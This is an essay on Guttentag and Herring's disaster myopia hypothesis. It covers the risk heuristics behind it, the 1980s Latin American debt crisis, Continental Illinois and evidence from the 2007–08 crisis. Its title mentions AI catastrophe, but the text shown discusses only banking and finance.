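# Disaster myopia: Guttentag and Herring's account of bank crises and its use to explain complacency about AI catastrophe

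## What disaster myopia means

Disaster myopia is a systematic tendency to underestimate the probability of very rare events that can do great damage. Jack Guttentag and Richard Herring, economists at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave it that name. In *Disaster Myopia in International Banking* (1986), they argued that it had affected the foreign banks that lent to countries including Mexico, Brazil and Argentina, where a debt crisis broke out in August 1982. The banks had lent so much that default by any one of several borrowers could have caused them large, perhaps catastrophic, losses.

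Guttentag and Herring set out the general argument in a 1984 article, *Credit Rationing and Financial Disorder*, which explained why a financial system tends to become more vulnerable to major shocks during long periods without one. In their 1986 essay, they applied the argument to international banks. They claim that the longer people go without a disaster, the less likely they think one is, and the more they therefore stand to lose when one comes.

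### Risk, uncertainty and shocks

The hypothesis depends on an old distinction in economics, which Guttentag and Herring take from John Maynard Keynes and Frank Knight. Under risk, people know the probability of an event with confidence, however small it may be. Under uncertainty they do not. A fair coin is a case of pure risk, because anyone who understands how a toss works can put the chance of heads at one half without having watched a single throw. Most events lie somewhere between the two extremes: people have some evidence about the probability and more or less confidence in the estimate they draw from it. (Modern finance often uses "risk" for something else, the spread of possible outcomes around the expected one.)

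That confidence can come from understanding the causes or from counting past cases. Counting works only if the event happens often compared with how often its causes change. Guttentag and Herring give the example of a plain that floods on average once in twenty-five years. If the land and the climate stay the same, a record of several hundred years will contain a dozen or more floods, and it may yield a good estimate of the probability of a flood in any given year, even though that probability is low.

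A severe economic shock can be just as rare but much less well understood, because the economy changes between one shock and the next. For instance, governments created the International Monetary Fund between the defaults of the 1930s and those of the 1980s, and bankers could easily convince themselves that the earlier experience no longer applied. Nobody can estimate the probability of a shock from so few cases, each from a different economy.

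Guttentag and Herring use "shock" to mean an event of this rare and very damaging sort, such as default by a whole category of borrowers or a run by depositors. Exposure is how much an institution would lose if a given shock occurred. They call a bank's exposure to insolvency "excessive" when the policies behind it rest on underestimates of the shock's probability. A bank that would fail in a crisis is therefore excessively exposed only if its policies rested on such underestimates. Guttentag and Herring admit that this is hard to establish when nobody knows the true probability.

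Experience does not reliably correct a bank's misjudgement of rare shocks. A baker who misjudges the demand for bread finds out the same day, but a bank that ignores a once-in-fifty-years shock may prosper for decades and may even take business from more careful rivals.

### Two rules of thumb

Economic theory did little to explain how people estimate probabilities in such conditions, so Guttentag and Herring borrowed two heuristics, or mental shortcuts, from psychological research on how people deal with unlikely but serious hazards.

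Someone using the availability heuristic judges how likely a thing is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman named the heuristic, and in ten experiments with 1,500 people they found that subjects relied on it even where they could have worked out the probability objectively. It usually works well enough because people remember common events more readily than rare ones. But other things also affect memory, including publicity and the time since the last case. Kunreuther, Ginsberg and colleagues (1978), in *Disaster Insurance Protection*, describe a breast cancer clinic in Manhattan that used to receive 30 to 40 calls a day. It received as many as 400 after the press reported the mastectomies of Betty Ford and Happy Rockefeller, the wives of prominent American politicians.

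Under the threshold heuristic, managers treat a probability as zero once it falls below some low level, because they cannot think about everything. This is reasonable for most everyday decisions. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, write of a "finite reservoir of concern" and point out that anyone who worried about every remote threat could not lead a productive life. The heuristic becomes a problem when the loss would be so large that even a very small chance of it deserves some thought.

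Guttentag and Herring relied heavily on a survey led by the economist Howard Kunreuther. In the spring and summer of 1974, Kunreuther and colleagues arranged interviews with 2,055 homeowners in 43 flood-prone areas across 13 states, and with 1,006 more in 18 earthquake-prone areas of California. Half had bought insurance against the hazard and half had not. The researchers wanted to know how the two groups differed.

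In standard economic theory, homeowners weigh the premium against possible losses and their probabilities, and anyone who dislikes risk should want to insure against ruin at a fair price. The federal government sold flood insurance on existing homes for well below a fair price, yet few people bought it. Rapid City, South Dakota, joined the programme in April 1971, but its residents held only 29 policies when a flood did $163 million of damage there in June 1972.

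The interviews suggested that many homeowners had never made the calculation. Kunreuther and Slovic report that a significant number knew nothing about the available insurance or had the terms wrong, and that many had little idea how likely a disaster was or what it would cost them. They were also surprised to find that a large number of the uninsured expected no federal help after a major disaster, so reliance on government aid does not explain why these people were uninsured.

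Laboratory experiments gave similar results. Experimenters offered people insurance against a series of gambles, each with a stated chance of losing a stated sum. They also ran a five-hour computer game in which players managed a farm, chose crops, fertilisers and insurance, and were paid according to how well the farm did. In both settings, people tended to insure against small, fairly likely losses but not against large, unlikely ones.

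A threshold would explain this buying pattern, but Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, also discuss another possible explanation. If each extra dollar lost hurts less than the one before, a person might rather risk a huge loss than accept the sure loss of a premium. Guttentag and Herring adopted the threshold explanation, though the buying pattern alone does not show which is correct.

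In a foreword to the book by Kunreuther and colleagues, the economist Kenneth Arrow wrote that people ought to pay less attention to less likely events, but that "the sensitivity goes down too rapidly as probability decreases".

This evidence supports the threshold better than it supports a slow fading of concern over the years, which matters most for banks. Kunreuther and colleagues interviewed people two years after Tropical Storm Agnes and three years after the San Fernando earthquake of February 1971. They could compare people who had lived through a disaster with people who had not, but a single round of interviews could not show whether a household's estimate of the risk fell over several decades. Even a recent disaster did not always persuade people to buy insurance. Eight months after the San Fernando earthquake, the Insurance Company of North America advertised earthquake cover in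 California's main newspapers and on television. It sold 61 policies the following month, and an average of 17 a month over the next seven months.

Still, the two heuristics would work together in a simple way. Just after a shock, everyone remembers it and thinks another is likely. Over the years the memory fades and the estimated probability falls, although a repeat may be no less likely. Guttentag and Herring write that the perceived probability becomes "a negative function of the length of time since the last shock". Eventually it falls below the threshold, and managers stop considering the risk. They let the firm's exposure rise and its capacity to absorb a loss decline. If most firms do this at once, the whole system becomes more fragile as people feel safer.

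### Not the same as impatience

"Myopia" is a slightly unfortunate word for this because it usually suggests impatience, or caring too little about what happens later. Kunreuther and Meyer (2020), in *Role of Heuristics and Biases in Decision-making for Low Probability Events*, use it in the usual way, for a focus on short time horizons when people weigh the costs and benefits of protection. They use "amnesia" for forgetting the lessons of past disasters too quickly, and "optimism" for underestimating the chance of loss, which includes treating a probability as too low to worry about. In these terms, disaster myopia is mostly amnesia and optimism.

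Disaster myopia differs from impatience, though both might lead a banker to make the same loans. An impatient banker may know that a loan book has a 2% chance of collapsing each year and not care, because the collapse will probably come after retirement. A disaster-myopic banker sincerely believes that the chance is nil, and may care deeply about the bank's survival. Guttentag and Herring recognise both problems in banking, and note that managers whose pay depends on short-term results can overexpose a bank even when they judge the probabilities correctly.

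The remedies also differ. For homeowners who are reluctant to pay now for protection later, Kunreuther and Meyer suggest a long-term loan that spreads the cost. A loan doesn't help someone who thinks there will be no flood. That person needs to see the probability presented differently, for example over a longer period. Kunreuther and Slovic calculate that a flood with a 1-in-100 chance each year has a 22% chance of happening at least once in 25 years.

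Herring kept to this meaning in later work. Discussing property booms with Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, he described a general human tendency to underestimate how likely a disaster is when the last one happened very long ago, and he did not mention impatience.

### When a falling estimate is reasonable

A person can lower their estimate of the risk during quiet years without making a mistake. An invented example, not taken from Guttentag and Herring, helps to explain why.

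Suppose a bank manager starts out believing that a certain shock has a 1 in 25 chance, or 4%, of happening in any year. After *t* years without a shock, the manager's estimate is 1/(25+*t*), so it falls to 1/50, or 2%, after 25 years and to 1/65, about 1.5%, after 40. Suppose the manager also ignores any probability below 2%. The manager then takes the shock into account for the first 25 years, but after the twenty-sixth quiet year the estimate is just under 2%, and the manager starts acting as though the shock could not happen.

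The formula itself is rational. It is a case of Bayesian updating, which means revising a probability as evidence arrives. The manager's starting belief carries the same weight as a 25-year record with one shock in it (technically, a beta distribution with parameters 1 and 24). Each quiet year adds a year to the record but no shock, so the estimate falls to one in 26, then one in 27, and so on. Someone who refused to lower the estimate at all after 40 quiet years would be ignoring evidence.

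Guttentag and Herring concede in a footnote that when shocks are very far apart, the Bayesian approach leads to the same behaviour as the availability heuristic. Under both, the perceived probability declines as time passes since the last shock, "and at some point reaches zero". They refer the reader to their 1984 article.

Only the first half of the footnote fits the example, because 1/(25+*t*) keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. More generally, a quiet year is compatible with any yearly probability of disaster short of certainty, so no finite run of quiet years can rule out a danger that a person initially thought possible. To reach exactly zero, a Bayesian needs a further assumption, most obviously a threshold like the manager's 2%.

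So the estimate can reasonably fall, but one error is to let it fall further than the evidence warrants. The last column of the table below shows the estimate of someone whose sense of the danger halves every ten years, as a memory might fade, though this rate is also invented.

| Quiet years | Revised by the evidence | The same, ignoring anything below 2% | Halving every ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
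| 0 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 2.0% |
| 25 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.7% |
| 40 | 1.5% | 0% | 0.25% |

Forty years without a shock are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If the true probability had stayed at 4% a year, a run that long would still occur about one time in five. The two ways of judging also respond differently when a shock comes. A Bayesian who saw a shock in the forty-first year would count two shocks in 66 years and raise the estimate from 1.5% to 3%. Someone who judges by the time since the last shock would disregard the quiet decades and return to their highest estimate.

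Rounding to zero is a separate error, and it can do harm even when the estimate is sound. A manager who rounds a 1.5% annual chance of a shock down to zero sets aside no reserves against it. The difference looks trivial in any one year, but by the same formula, the chance of at least one shock in the 25 years after those first 40 is 25/89, or about 28%.

The remaining error is to treat every quiet year as equally good evidence, as the formula does, even when the underlying conditions have changed. Guttentag and Herring's contrast between floods and economic shocks should put people on guard against this. Equal weighting is reasonable on a plain where the land and the climate stay the same, but banks in the 1970s were not in that position. Interest rates had become much more volatile, and most international loans carried floating rates, so a jump in rates fell directly on the borrowing countries.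 Suppose the causes of the shock in the example changed in a similar way 30 years into the quiet period. Then only the last ten years are evidence about the present danger. If the manager starts again from 4% at the time of the change, the estimate in year 40 is 1/35, or 2.9%, which is nearly twice as high as before and well above the level at which the manager stops paying attention.

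## Why banks and their supervisors did not correct the error

A manager who stops thinking about a danger does limited harm if somebody else notices. The directors might object, careful rivals might do better, or a supervisor might step in. Much of Guttentag and Herring's essay explains why none of this happened to the banks that lent heavily abroad in the 1970s.

### Long calms and sudden losses

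Losses on foreign lending tend to come all at once, after long periods with hardly any. Guttentag and Herring go back to the fourteenth century, when Edward III of England defaulted and ruined three great Florentine banks. In the next century, the Medici knew the danger and forbade loans to sovereigns in the agreements that set up their subsidiaries, but they later began to make exceptions. They lent heavily to Edward IV of England and Charles the Bold of Burgundy, whose defaults contributed to the Medici bank's decline.

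The main modern example before the 1980s is the foreign bonds that Americans bought in the 1920s. Only two of some 800 issues had any interruption in payments during the decade. According to Guttentag and Herring, 84% of the bonds issued from 1920 to 1930 were in some degree of default by 1937.

They cite Ilse Mintz's *Deterioration in the Quality of Foreign Bonds Issued in the United States* (1951) for these figures, but the 84% does not fit Mintz's main results. Mintz found that 18% of the lending in 1920–24, and 50% in 1925–29, went to borrowers who defaulted in the 1930s. The NBER's *Default Index of Foreign Government Bonds Publicly Offered in United States*, weighted by the amount issued each quarter, gives about 36% for 1920 to 1930. A looser definition of default does not explain the gap, because Mintz's chapter *The Default Index* (1951) also counts partial defaults. The lower figure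 seems safer to use, and it is still a very bad result after a decade of almost perfect payment.

Mintz's figures also show that the lending got worse while the record still looked excellent. Most of the later defaults were in Latin America and central and eastern Europe. These regions took 27% of the money lent in 1920–24 and 58% in 1925–29, according to the regional totals in Mintz's *Geographic Shifts in Foreign Loans* (1951).

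The average risk premium investors accepted on new foreign bonds fell from 2.18 percentage points in 1925 to 2.00 in 1928, even though the share of these bonds that eventually failed rose from 30% to 65%. In the chapter *An Interpretation* (1951), Mintz considers the complete absence of defaults on foreign government bonds at the time the most important single reason why investors grew less cautious.

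Four decades later, banks were making the loans themselves. Latin America's outstanding debt rose from $29 billion at the end of 1970 to $327 billion in 1982, according to Federal Reserve History's *Latin American Debt Crisis of the 1980s*. In December 1982, four months after the crisis broke out, nine large US banks had claims equal to 48.8% of their capital on Brazil and 45.2% on Mexico. If both countries had repudiated these debts, the nine banks together would have lost 94% of their capital.

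Some banks were more exposed than these averages suggest. Eight of the ten largest US banks each disclosed loans totaling more than its equity to five troubled countries (Argentina, Brazil, Chile, Mexico and Yugoslavia). At three of the eight, the loans were more than twice equity.

However, the nine banks had even larger claims on Japan (73.3% of capital) and the United Kingdom (55.2%), so a large exposure is not in itself a sign of disaster myopia.

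American law limited how much a national bank could lend to any one borrower, but it did not treat a country as one borrower. A Mexican airline and a Mexican steelmaker, for example, counted separately if each could earn enough pesos from its own business to cover its loan and used the loan in that business. Yet both needed dollars to pay an American bank. If Mexico ran short of dollars, or its government stopped people from buying them, both would stop paying at the same time. Guttentag and Herring call this a transfer shock. A bank could obey the lending limit with every borrower and still have half its capital at risk in one country.

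### Why the banks did not find out

Foreign lending was profitable as long as nothing went wrong. In a 1982 survey by the Group of 30, an international body that studies finance, two-thirds of banks said foreign lending was more profitable than domestic lending. Citibank's losses from 1971 to 1980 averaged 0.29% of its foreign loans, compared with 0.70% of its domestic ones. But a bank would see figures like these in any quiet period before a shock, however likely the shock was.

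The banks also had to lend where people wanted to borrow. In early 1982, a large Japanese bank gave Guttentag and Herring two ranked lists of countries. Those to which it was willing to lend the most were the United States, West Germany, Canada, Australia and Switzerland. Those to which it had lent the most were Mexico, Brazil, Italy, England and Canada. Only Canada was on both lists. The countries the bank preferred did not necessarily need its money, whereas a country that imports more than it exports usually has to borrow the difference.

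Banks routinely lent to these countries without adequate figures for their total foreign debt, and they gave too little weight to the chance that several large borrowers would get into trouble together. The economist Sebastian Edwards used loan interest rates from 1976 to 1980 to estimate how likely lenders thought default was. Over that period, the estimate fell for Argentina, Mexico and Uruguay, rose slightly for Brazil, and rose significantly only for Venezuela. Guttentag and Herring think the true danger was, if anything, growing, though nobody can measure it directly.

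The 1920s give some reason to doubt that better information would have helped. Mintz concludes that the bankers of that decade were not generally ignorant about their borrowers. They studied budgets, trade figures and debt records, and some sent experts abroad. One banking house defended its loans to Peru by noting that the country's exports had risen 31% between 1926 and 1928, and the government's ordinary revenue 20%. The bankers mistakenly expected such trends to continue, even though they depended on an enormous expansion of credit.

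Few people in a bank had much reason to look for bad news. A loan officer's pay and influence grew with current lending, and a consultant told Guttentag and Herring that most large US banks tied incentive pay to annual results. If a loan went bad ten years later, the officer who made it would probably have moved to another job, perhaps at another bank. The staff responsible for limiting exposure could not point to profits of their own, so they lost influence as lending grew. Banks set aside reserves mainly for losses that had already happened or that recurred regularly, such as those on consumer loans. Tax law discouraged them from saving for a rare shock.

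Banks may also have expected governments to protect them. A government is more likely to help when many banks are in trouble at once, so each bank has a reason to keep its capital and exposures close to those of its peers. If all banks do this, one country's default becomes a problem for the whole banking system.

Annual bonuses and the hope of a government rescue can both lead a bank to lend too much even if it knows how likely a default is (a case of moral hazard). Guttentag and Herring claim that they also discourage the bank from finding out. Estimating the likelihood costs money, and the estimate is worth little to a banker who expects to have left the bank before a default or expects the government to cover the loss.

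### Why short loans did not protect everyone

Senior managers also had less reason to worry because they thought they could get out in time. Guttentag and Herring call this the policy of revocable commitments, under which a bank takes only positions it believes it can reverse at short notice. In foreign lending, this mostly meant making short loans. Citibank wrote in its 1981 annual report that shorter maturities reduced country risk because they let the bank adjust its exposure as conditions changed. A banker who expects to see a crisis coming and get out first has little need to know how likely one is over the next ten years.

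The policy can work for one bank but not for all of them at once. Suppose ten banks have each lent a country $1 billion for six months, and the country has $2 billion in foreign currency. If one or two banks become nervous and refuse to renew their loans, the country can repay them. If all ten refuse, it cannot repay the other eight, because it spent the money on things such as factories, roads or imports, which it cannot turn back into dollars within six months.

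The first banks to pull out of a country may also start the crisis, because the other banks see them leaving, lose confidence in the country and try to follow. A six-month loan then becomes indefinite, because the country cannot repay it and nobody will take it over. The error is a fallacy of composition, the assumption that what is true of each member of a group is true of the whole group. Each bank could correctly tell its directors that its loans were short-term, but the banks as a group could not get out.

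### What competition did to careful banks

Guttentag and Herring give no figures for how a careless bank takes business from a careful one, but an invented example shows how it could happen.

Suppose there is a 4% chance each year of a shock in which lenders lose half of what they have lent to a country. The expected loss is half of 4%, or 2% of the loan each year. A careful bank must therefore charge about 2 percentage points more than it would on a safe loan to break even in the long run. On a loan of $100 million, that is $2 million a year, and after 25 years the bank would have the $50 million it needs to cover one shock.

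A rival that treats the danger of a shock as zero can charge 2 points less and report the same profit, so borrowers will prefer it. If the chance of a shock is 4% each year, the rival has about a 66% chance of getting through ten years without one, and about a 44% chance of getting through 20. Until a shock comes, it looks like the better-run bank. The careful bank can match the lower rate and give up its reserve, or keep its rate and lose the business. Either way, the market prices loans as though no shock could happen.

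Rivals of this kind could enter the market in the 1970s. Between 1973 and 1980, an average of 66 financial institutions a year made their first international loans in the Euroloan market. In the Group of 30 survey, 70% of respondents rated aggressive pricing by such newcomers as a very important pressure on lending margins.

Thinner margins then gave banks a reason to hold less capital. Suppose a bank earns $1 a year on every $100 it lends and holds $8 of capital against it, a 12.5% return on capital. If competition cuts the margin to 75 cents, the bank can still report 12.5% by holding only $6 of capital (ignoring the cost of the deposits that replace the other $2), but it can then absorb only three-quarters of the loss it could before. Once most banks have done this, the lower level of capital becomes normal and lenders set their prices by it, so when margins next fall, banks start from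 that lower level.

Some firms resisted the competitive pressure to lend. In the late 1920s, American bankers were seeking borrowers around the world, and an official at the Department of Commerce had heard of some 29 of their representatives in Colombia at one time. But of the banking houses that Mintz studied, J. P. Morgan and Kuhn, Loeb were the only two that lent less in the second half of the decade than in the first, and their bonds had the second and third lowest default rates. These houses sold bonds to the public instead of keeping the loans, so the comparison with the 1970s is loose. Still, their example suggests that a firm with a strong reputation could safely turn business away.

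### Why warnings did not help

People did warn the banks. According to Federal Reserve History, Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, criticised them in a 1977 speech at Columbia University for taking excessive risks in the Third World. In May 1980, Guttentag and Herring wrote that the probability of a shock appeared to have risen, because several debtor countries had become financially weaker and several major banks had concentrated their lending on those countries. In June 1981, they argued in the *ABA Banking Journal*, a trade magazine, that a global debt crisis was looming. Jack Guenther, a senior vice-president of Citibank, argued against them.

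Banks kept lending, and in many places they lent faster. The International Monetary Fund found that all the non-oil developing countries that restructured their bank debt, or were doing so, between 1978 and the third quarter of 1983 had received a very rapid increase in bank loans before their difficulties began. Some of the increase came from credit that banks had already promised, but much of it was new short-term lending. Part of this money helped local residents move their savings out of the country. Major banks should have noticed, because their own deposits from those residents were rising.

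Guttentag and Herring attribute the slow reaction to cognitive dissonance. When new evidence suggests that a past decision was foolish, people protect their self-esteem by ignoring the evidence, rejecting it or changing some other belief so that the decision still looks sensible. A banker who has lent half the bank's capital to one country has a stronger motive to do this than one who has lent a twentieth. Warnings are therefore least effective when exposure is highest.

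The late surge in lending is weaker evidence of cognitive dissonance than it looks. A banker who believes that Mexico is about to default may still lend it more money, because a new loan might keep the country paying interest on its old ones. Guttentag and Herring call this the "quicksand" aspect of high exposure. They also point out that cognitive dissonance can follow a reasonable decision that went wrong, so finding it in 1982 would not prove that the original loans were myopic. They expect banks with good sources and careful habits of inquiry to change their minds sooner.

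In the 1920s, bankers dismissed warnings without openly disputing them. The president of Peru's Reserve Bank came to New York in 1927 and told bankers that they were lending far too much and should cut their loans by at least half. Thomas Lamont of J. P. Morgan criticised indiscriminate lending the same year. But most of the warnings were general, Mintz writes, and bankers often decided that they did not apply to the loan they were about to make.

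### What supervisors could do

Bank supervisors do not have to compete for borrowers, but they live through the same quiet years as the bankers and tend to share their optimism. That optimism may persist even after a crisis has begun. Cheng, a vice-president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, describes how the central banks of Britain, France and the United States underestimated the run on Credit Anstalt, Austria's largest bank, in May 1931. After three weeks of argument, they lent the Austrian central bank $14 million, which lasted five days.

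Even a supervisor who sees the danger cannot prove it. Supervisors mostly check a bank's present condition, and even the computerised early-warning systems of the 1980s were designed to detect trouble that had already started. A bank with healthy loans and good profits passes such a check, though a shock might ruin it. If the supervisor objects, the bank can reply that the shock is extremely unlikely, and nobody knows the probability well enough to settle the matter. American supervisors did not believe they had the competence or legal authority to limit a bank's exposure because of such a risk.

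So the agencies chose a milder method, which Guttentag and Herring call "measure and confront". They defined country exposure uniformly, so that each bank could compare its own figure with those of other banks. They checked that the bank had a proper system for deciding how much to lend to each country, and made sure its directors heard about any exposure above a certain level. This helps if the directors did not know how much the bank had lent to Brazil, but does little if they know and think Brazil is safe, or if they fear losing business to rivals. The agencies also adopted the method only after exposures had become very high.

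The savings and loan industry, which specialised in mortgages, had a similar experience. A jump in interest rates brought it close to insolvency between 1978 and 1981, but its federal supervisor did not begin to develop an approach to measuring and confronting interest-rate risk until 1984.

After the debt crisis, supervisors turned mainly to capital requirements. More capital helps a bank survive any shock, including one that nobody has thought of. But the rules used the book value of capital, the figure in the accounts, which a bank could raise without becoming stronger. In 1985, for example, many US banks sold their headquarters buildings, which turned an old gain in property value into a reported profit and improved their official capital ratios.

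A bank that holds more capital may take on more exposure, which can leave it as close to insolvency as before. Supervisors can try to prevent this by requiring extra capital for each kind of exposure, but they would have to recognise the danger before the shock. After the debt crisis, they demanded extra capital mostly for loans to countries already struggling to pay. As far as Guttentag and Herring knew, no supervisor had tried to require extra capital for a bank's exposure to runs by its own lenders.

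Guttentag and Herring would rather have supervisors list the shocks that have more than a trivial chance of happening, and then limit how much a bank could lose from them, much as existing rules limit loans to a single borrower. The advantage is that a supervisor can limit the damage from a shock without knowing its probability. If each bank could lend no more than 10% of its capital to any one country, a total loss in both Brazil and Mexico would cost it 20% of its capital. In 1982, such a loss would have cost the nine banks 94% of their capital.

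The 10% limit is only an illustration, but it shows how crude such a limit could be. It would also have forced the nine banks to cut their lending to Japan, Canada and Switzerland. A supervisor who wanted to treat Switzerland differently from Mexico would have to judge which was more dangerous, which would again mean arguing about probabilities. Guttentag and Herring accept that any limit, like any capital requirement, is somewhat arbitrary. International competition is a problem for both, because a country that is much stricter than its neighbours puts its own banks at a disadvantage.

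Guttentag and Herring also reject a fatalistic argument for doing nothing, which is that banks cannot prepare for many unlikely disasters, such as a nuclear war or an economic depression, and so have no reason to single out a few. They reply that fatalism makes sense only when a bank can neither avoid a danger nor significantly reduce the harm. A bank probably cannot stop Mexico from running out of dollars, but it can decide how much to lend to Mexico.

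## Does the evidence support it?

Guttentag and Herring concede that nobody can prove disaster myopia. When nobody knows the true probability of a shock, nobody can show beforehand that a bank has underestimated it. The shock happening would not prove it either, because an event correctly given a 1% chance will still sometimes happen. They still think an informed judgement is possible, and compare disaster myopia to the many diseases that doctors recognised by their symptoms before they could test for the cause. One symptom is a lack of information. If a bank does not know how much it would lose in a shock, its managers have probably not thought about how likely one is.

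Poor information at a bank is limited evidence of disaster myopia, because a bank that counts on a government rescue may be just as badly informed. Better evidence would come from a warning issued before a crisis, or from situations in which bankers who misjudged the danger would act differently from those who understood it.

### A warning about short-term borrowing

The 1986 essay contains such a warning. Guttentag and Herring did not want readers to dismiss their account of the debt crisis as hindsight, so they applied the same reasoning to funding shocks, in which lenders suddenly stop renewing a bank's short-term loans. Funding shocks had not yet caused a general crisis.

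A bank can prepare for an unexpected need for cash by holding assets it can sell quickly, or it can rely on being able to borrow. Large American banks increasingly relied on borrowing after 1961, when Citibank began to issue certificates of deposit that investors could trade. Borrowing was cheaper because a bank pays for borrowed money only while it needs it, but gives up income on liquid assets for as long as it holds them.

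By March 1984, Continental Illinois, a large Chicago bank, was financing 82.5% of its long-term assets with money that lenders could withdraw at short notice. The share was similar at other large banks, including Morgan Guaranty (81.6%) and Citibank (72.2%), but only 18.7% at banks with assets of $1 billion to $3 billion.

Continental's troubles began in July 1982 with the failure of Penn Square Bank, from which it had bought large shares in doubtful energy loans. American lenders withdrew, and Continental replaced their money with very short-term loans from foreign banks. On 8 May 1984, a rumour spread that Continental was about to go bankrupt. The foreign banks withdrew their money, and Continental soon had to borrow $3.7 billion from the Federal Reserve, and later more than $7 billion. Nine days after the rumour, the federal authorities guaranteed all of Continental's creditors, which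 they had never done for a bank before. The run continued, and banks told Guttentag and Herring that they still would not lend because the guarantee lacked explicit legal safeguards. The authorities eventually took control of the bank.

Several sizeable banks had already suffered runs in the previous decade, but the panic had not spread widely, and the other big banks saw little reason to change. From 1981 to 1984, the largest banks reduced their dependence on short-term money by less than a tenth, while smaller banks reduced theirs by about a third. Guttentag and Herring thought significant change was very unlikely until a major funding shock occurred, though they said they could not show that one would occur.

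In September 2007, 21 years after the essay, the British mortgage bank Northern Rock could no longer raise money in the markets it depended on and had to ask the Bank of England for an emergency loan. In 2008, lenders withdrew funding from the American investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers.

The essay describes much of what happened in the 2007–08 financial crisis. Guttentag and Herring expected a funding shock to follow doubts about whether a bank was solvent, and in 2007 lenders doubted the value of banks' mortgage investments. They also expected trouble to spread because lenders could not tell which banks had large claims on a failing one. Haldane (2009), then the Bank of England's executive director for financial stability, made the same point about Lehman in his speech *Why banks failed the stress test*. A bank would have needed to know the whole network of claims among financial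 firms to understand the full consequences of Lehman's failure.

Guttentag and Herring had found a real weakness and understood how it could cause a crisis, but this does not show that bankers underestimated the chance of one. A warning with no date becomes more likely to come true the longer one waits. A bank that knew in 1986 how likely a crisis was and thought the profits were worth the risk could have suffered the same run.

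### Three explanations

Bankers may have misjudged the danger, which is the disaster myopia hypothesis. They may instead have understood it and expected others to bear the losses, which is moral hazard. Or they may have estimated the danger reasonably and been unlucky. The table shows roughly what we would expect to see in each case.

| | Misjudged the danger | Knew, but expected others to pay | Judged well, but were unlucky |
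|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' own savings | Exposed to the danger | In safer assets where possible | Exposed, if the return seemed worth it |
| Banks' internal tests | Mild, because a severe case seems absurd | Mild, because nobody wants to see the result | Severe, with a low probability attached |
| Well-informed outsiders | Do better than bankers with their own money | Do no better | Do no better |

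Several of these can be true at once, even within one bank. Guttentag and Herring think neglect of rare shocks probably does more than moral hazard to make the banking system as a whole vulnerable.

The Continental case shows why disaster myopia and the expectation of a rescue are hard to separate. Its managers and shareholders lost heavily, so they had good reason to fear a run. Its creditors had less to fear, because governments usually protected the creditors of large banks. Just before the run, 66 banks had claims on Continental larger than their own capital. They may not have thought about what would happen if it failed, or they may have thought about it and expected a rescue.

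### What bankers did with their own money

After the 2008 crisis, many people blamed bankers' pay. Bhagat and Bolton (2011) call this view the "Managerial Incentives Hypothesis". It holds that pay schemes led executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders. If executives knew a crash was likely, we would expect them to have sold their own shares before it happened.

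Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010), in *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, checked whether the chief executives of American banks sold their shares ahead of the crisis. The sample was 95 banks with full data on pay and shareholdings. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options worth more than eight times that year's pay. Over the next two years, the average loss on shares was $31.5 million and the median was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters of the chief executives reported no sales.

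Banks whose chief executives had more to gain or lose from changes in the share price also did worse. A one-standard-deviation increase in that amount was associated with a return 9.6 percentage points lower between July 2007 and December 2008. Larger cash bonuses were not associated with worse results once Fahlenbrach and Stulz allowed for other differences between the banks.

This is good evidence that most chief executives did not expect a crash, but weaker evidence against moral hazard, because an executive can lose a fortune in a crash and still gain overall from the risky lending. Suppose risky lending brings a chief executive an extra $10 million in cash every year for five years, and the crash then costs them $31 million in shares. They are still $19 million better off than they would have been without the risky lending.

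Shareholders can also gain from risk at other people's expense, because if a bank fails they lose only what they invested, and its creditors or the deposit insurer bear the rest. A chief executive who owns many shares may therefore take gambles that are good for shareholders and bad for taxpayers. That could explain why the banks whose chief executives had the most at stake did worst. It does not explain why so few chief executives sold their shares in 2007, unless they had protected themselves in ways the share records do not show.

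Chief executives may also have known less than the people who handled mortgages every day. In *Wall Street and the Housing Bubble*, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2014) used public records to trace when such people bought and sold their own homes. They studied 400 managers in the mortgage securitisation business, which turns mortgages into investments that banks can trade, and found most of them through the attendance list of an industry conference in early 2006. They compared these managers with 400 stock analysts who did not cover housebuilders and 400 lawyers who did not practise real estate law, tracing their home purchases and sales in the same way.

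Home purchases are a useful test because a home is a large investment and no bailout would cover a manager's loss on it. Managers who saw the crash coming should have sold property in 2004–06, or at least avoided buying more. In 2005 they made 12.1 purchases of second or more expensive homes per 100 homeowners, compared with 7.0 for the analysts and 8.2 for the lawyers. They gave up homes without replacing them at a rate of 2.4 per 100, compared with 4.4 for the analysts and 6.0 for the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for whether people already owned several homes, the difference in purchases between managers and analysts is clear, but the difference between managers and lawyers could be due to chance.

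The managers had also become richer. The average income of those who bought homes was 37% higher in 2004–06 than in 2000–03, compared with 16% for the analysts. But Cheng and colleagues found little sign that the managers spent more cautiously relative to their income than the others did. Many of the homes they bought in the boom were back on the market by 2009, which suggests that they had expected their high incomes to last.

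Both studies make it hard to believe that most of these people secretly expected a crash. They do not show that anyone should have expected one, and Cheng and colleagues accept that a rational person with the same information might have missed the bubble too.

In an earlier draft, Cheng, Raina and Xiong (2012) reported that real estate lawyers had done better with their own homes than the securitisation managers. If so, some outsiders apparently had information or judgement that the managers lacked, which counts against bad luck as the explanation for the managers' results. But the draft is preliminary, and the lawyers' success in one housing cycle may itself have been luck.

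### What banks tested for

Banks' risk models are better evidence of whether their estimates were reasonable. Haldane argues that many of these models were almost bound to produce disaster myopia because they relied on data from an unusually calm period, the years from 1998 to 2007, which he calls the "Golden Decade". Over the long run, British economic growth had varied more than four times as much as it did in those years.

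British regulators required banks to assess how they would fare in the sort of bad year that comes once in 25 years. In 2007, the worst growth figure of the previous 25 years was −1.4%. Over the period since 1857, the average for such a year was −3.8%. A bank that looked only at the previous 25 years would have prepared for a much milder recession than one that used the record since 1857.

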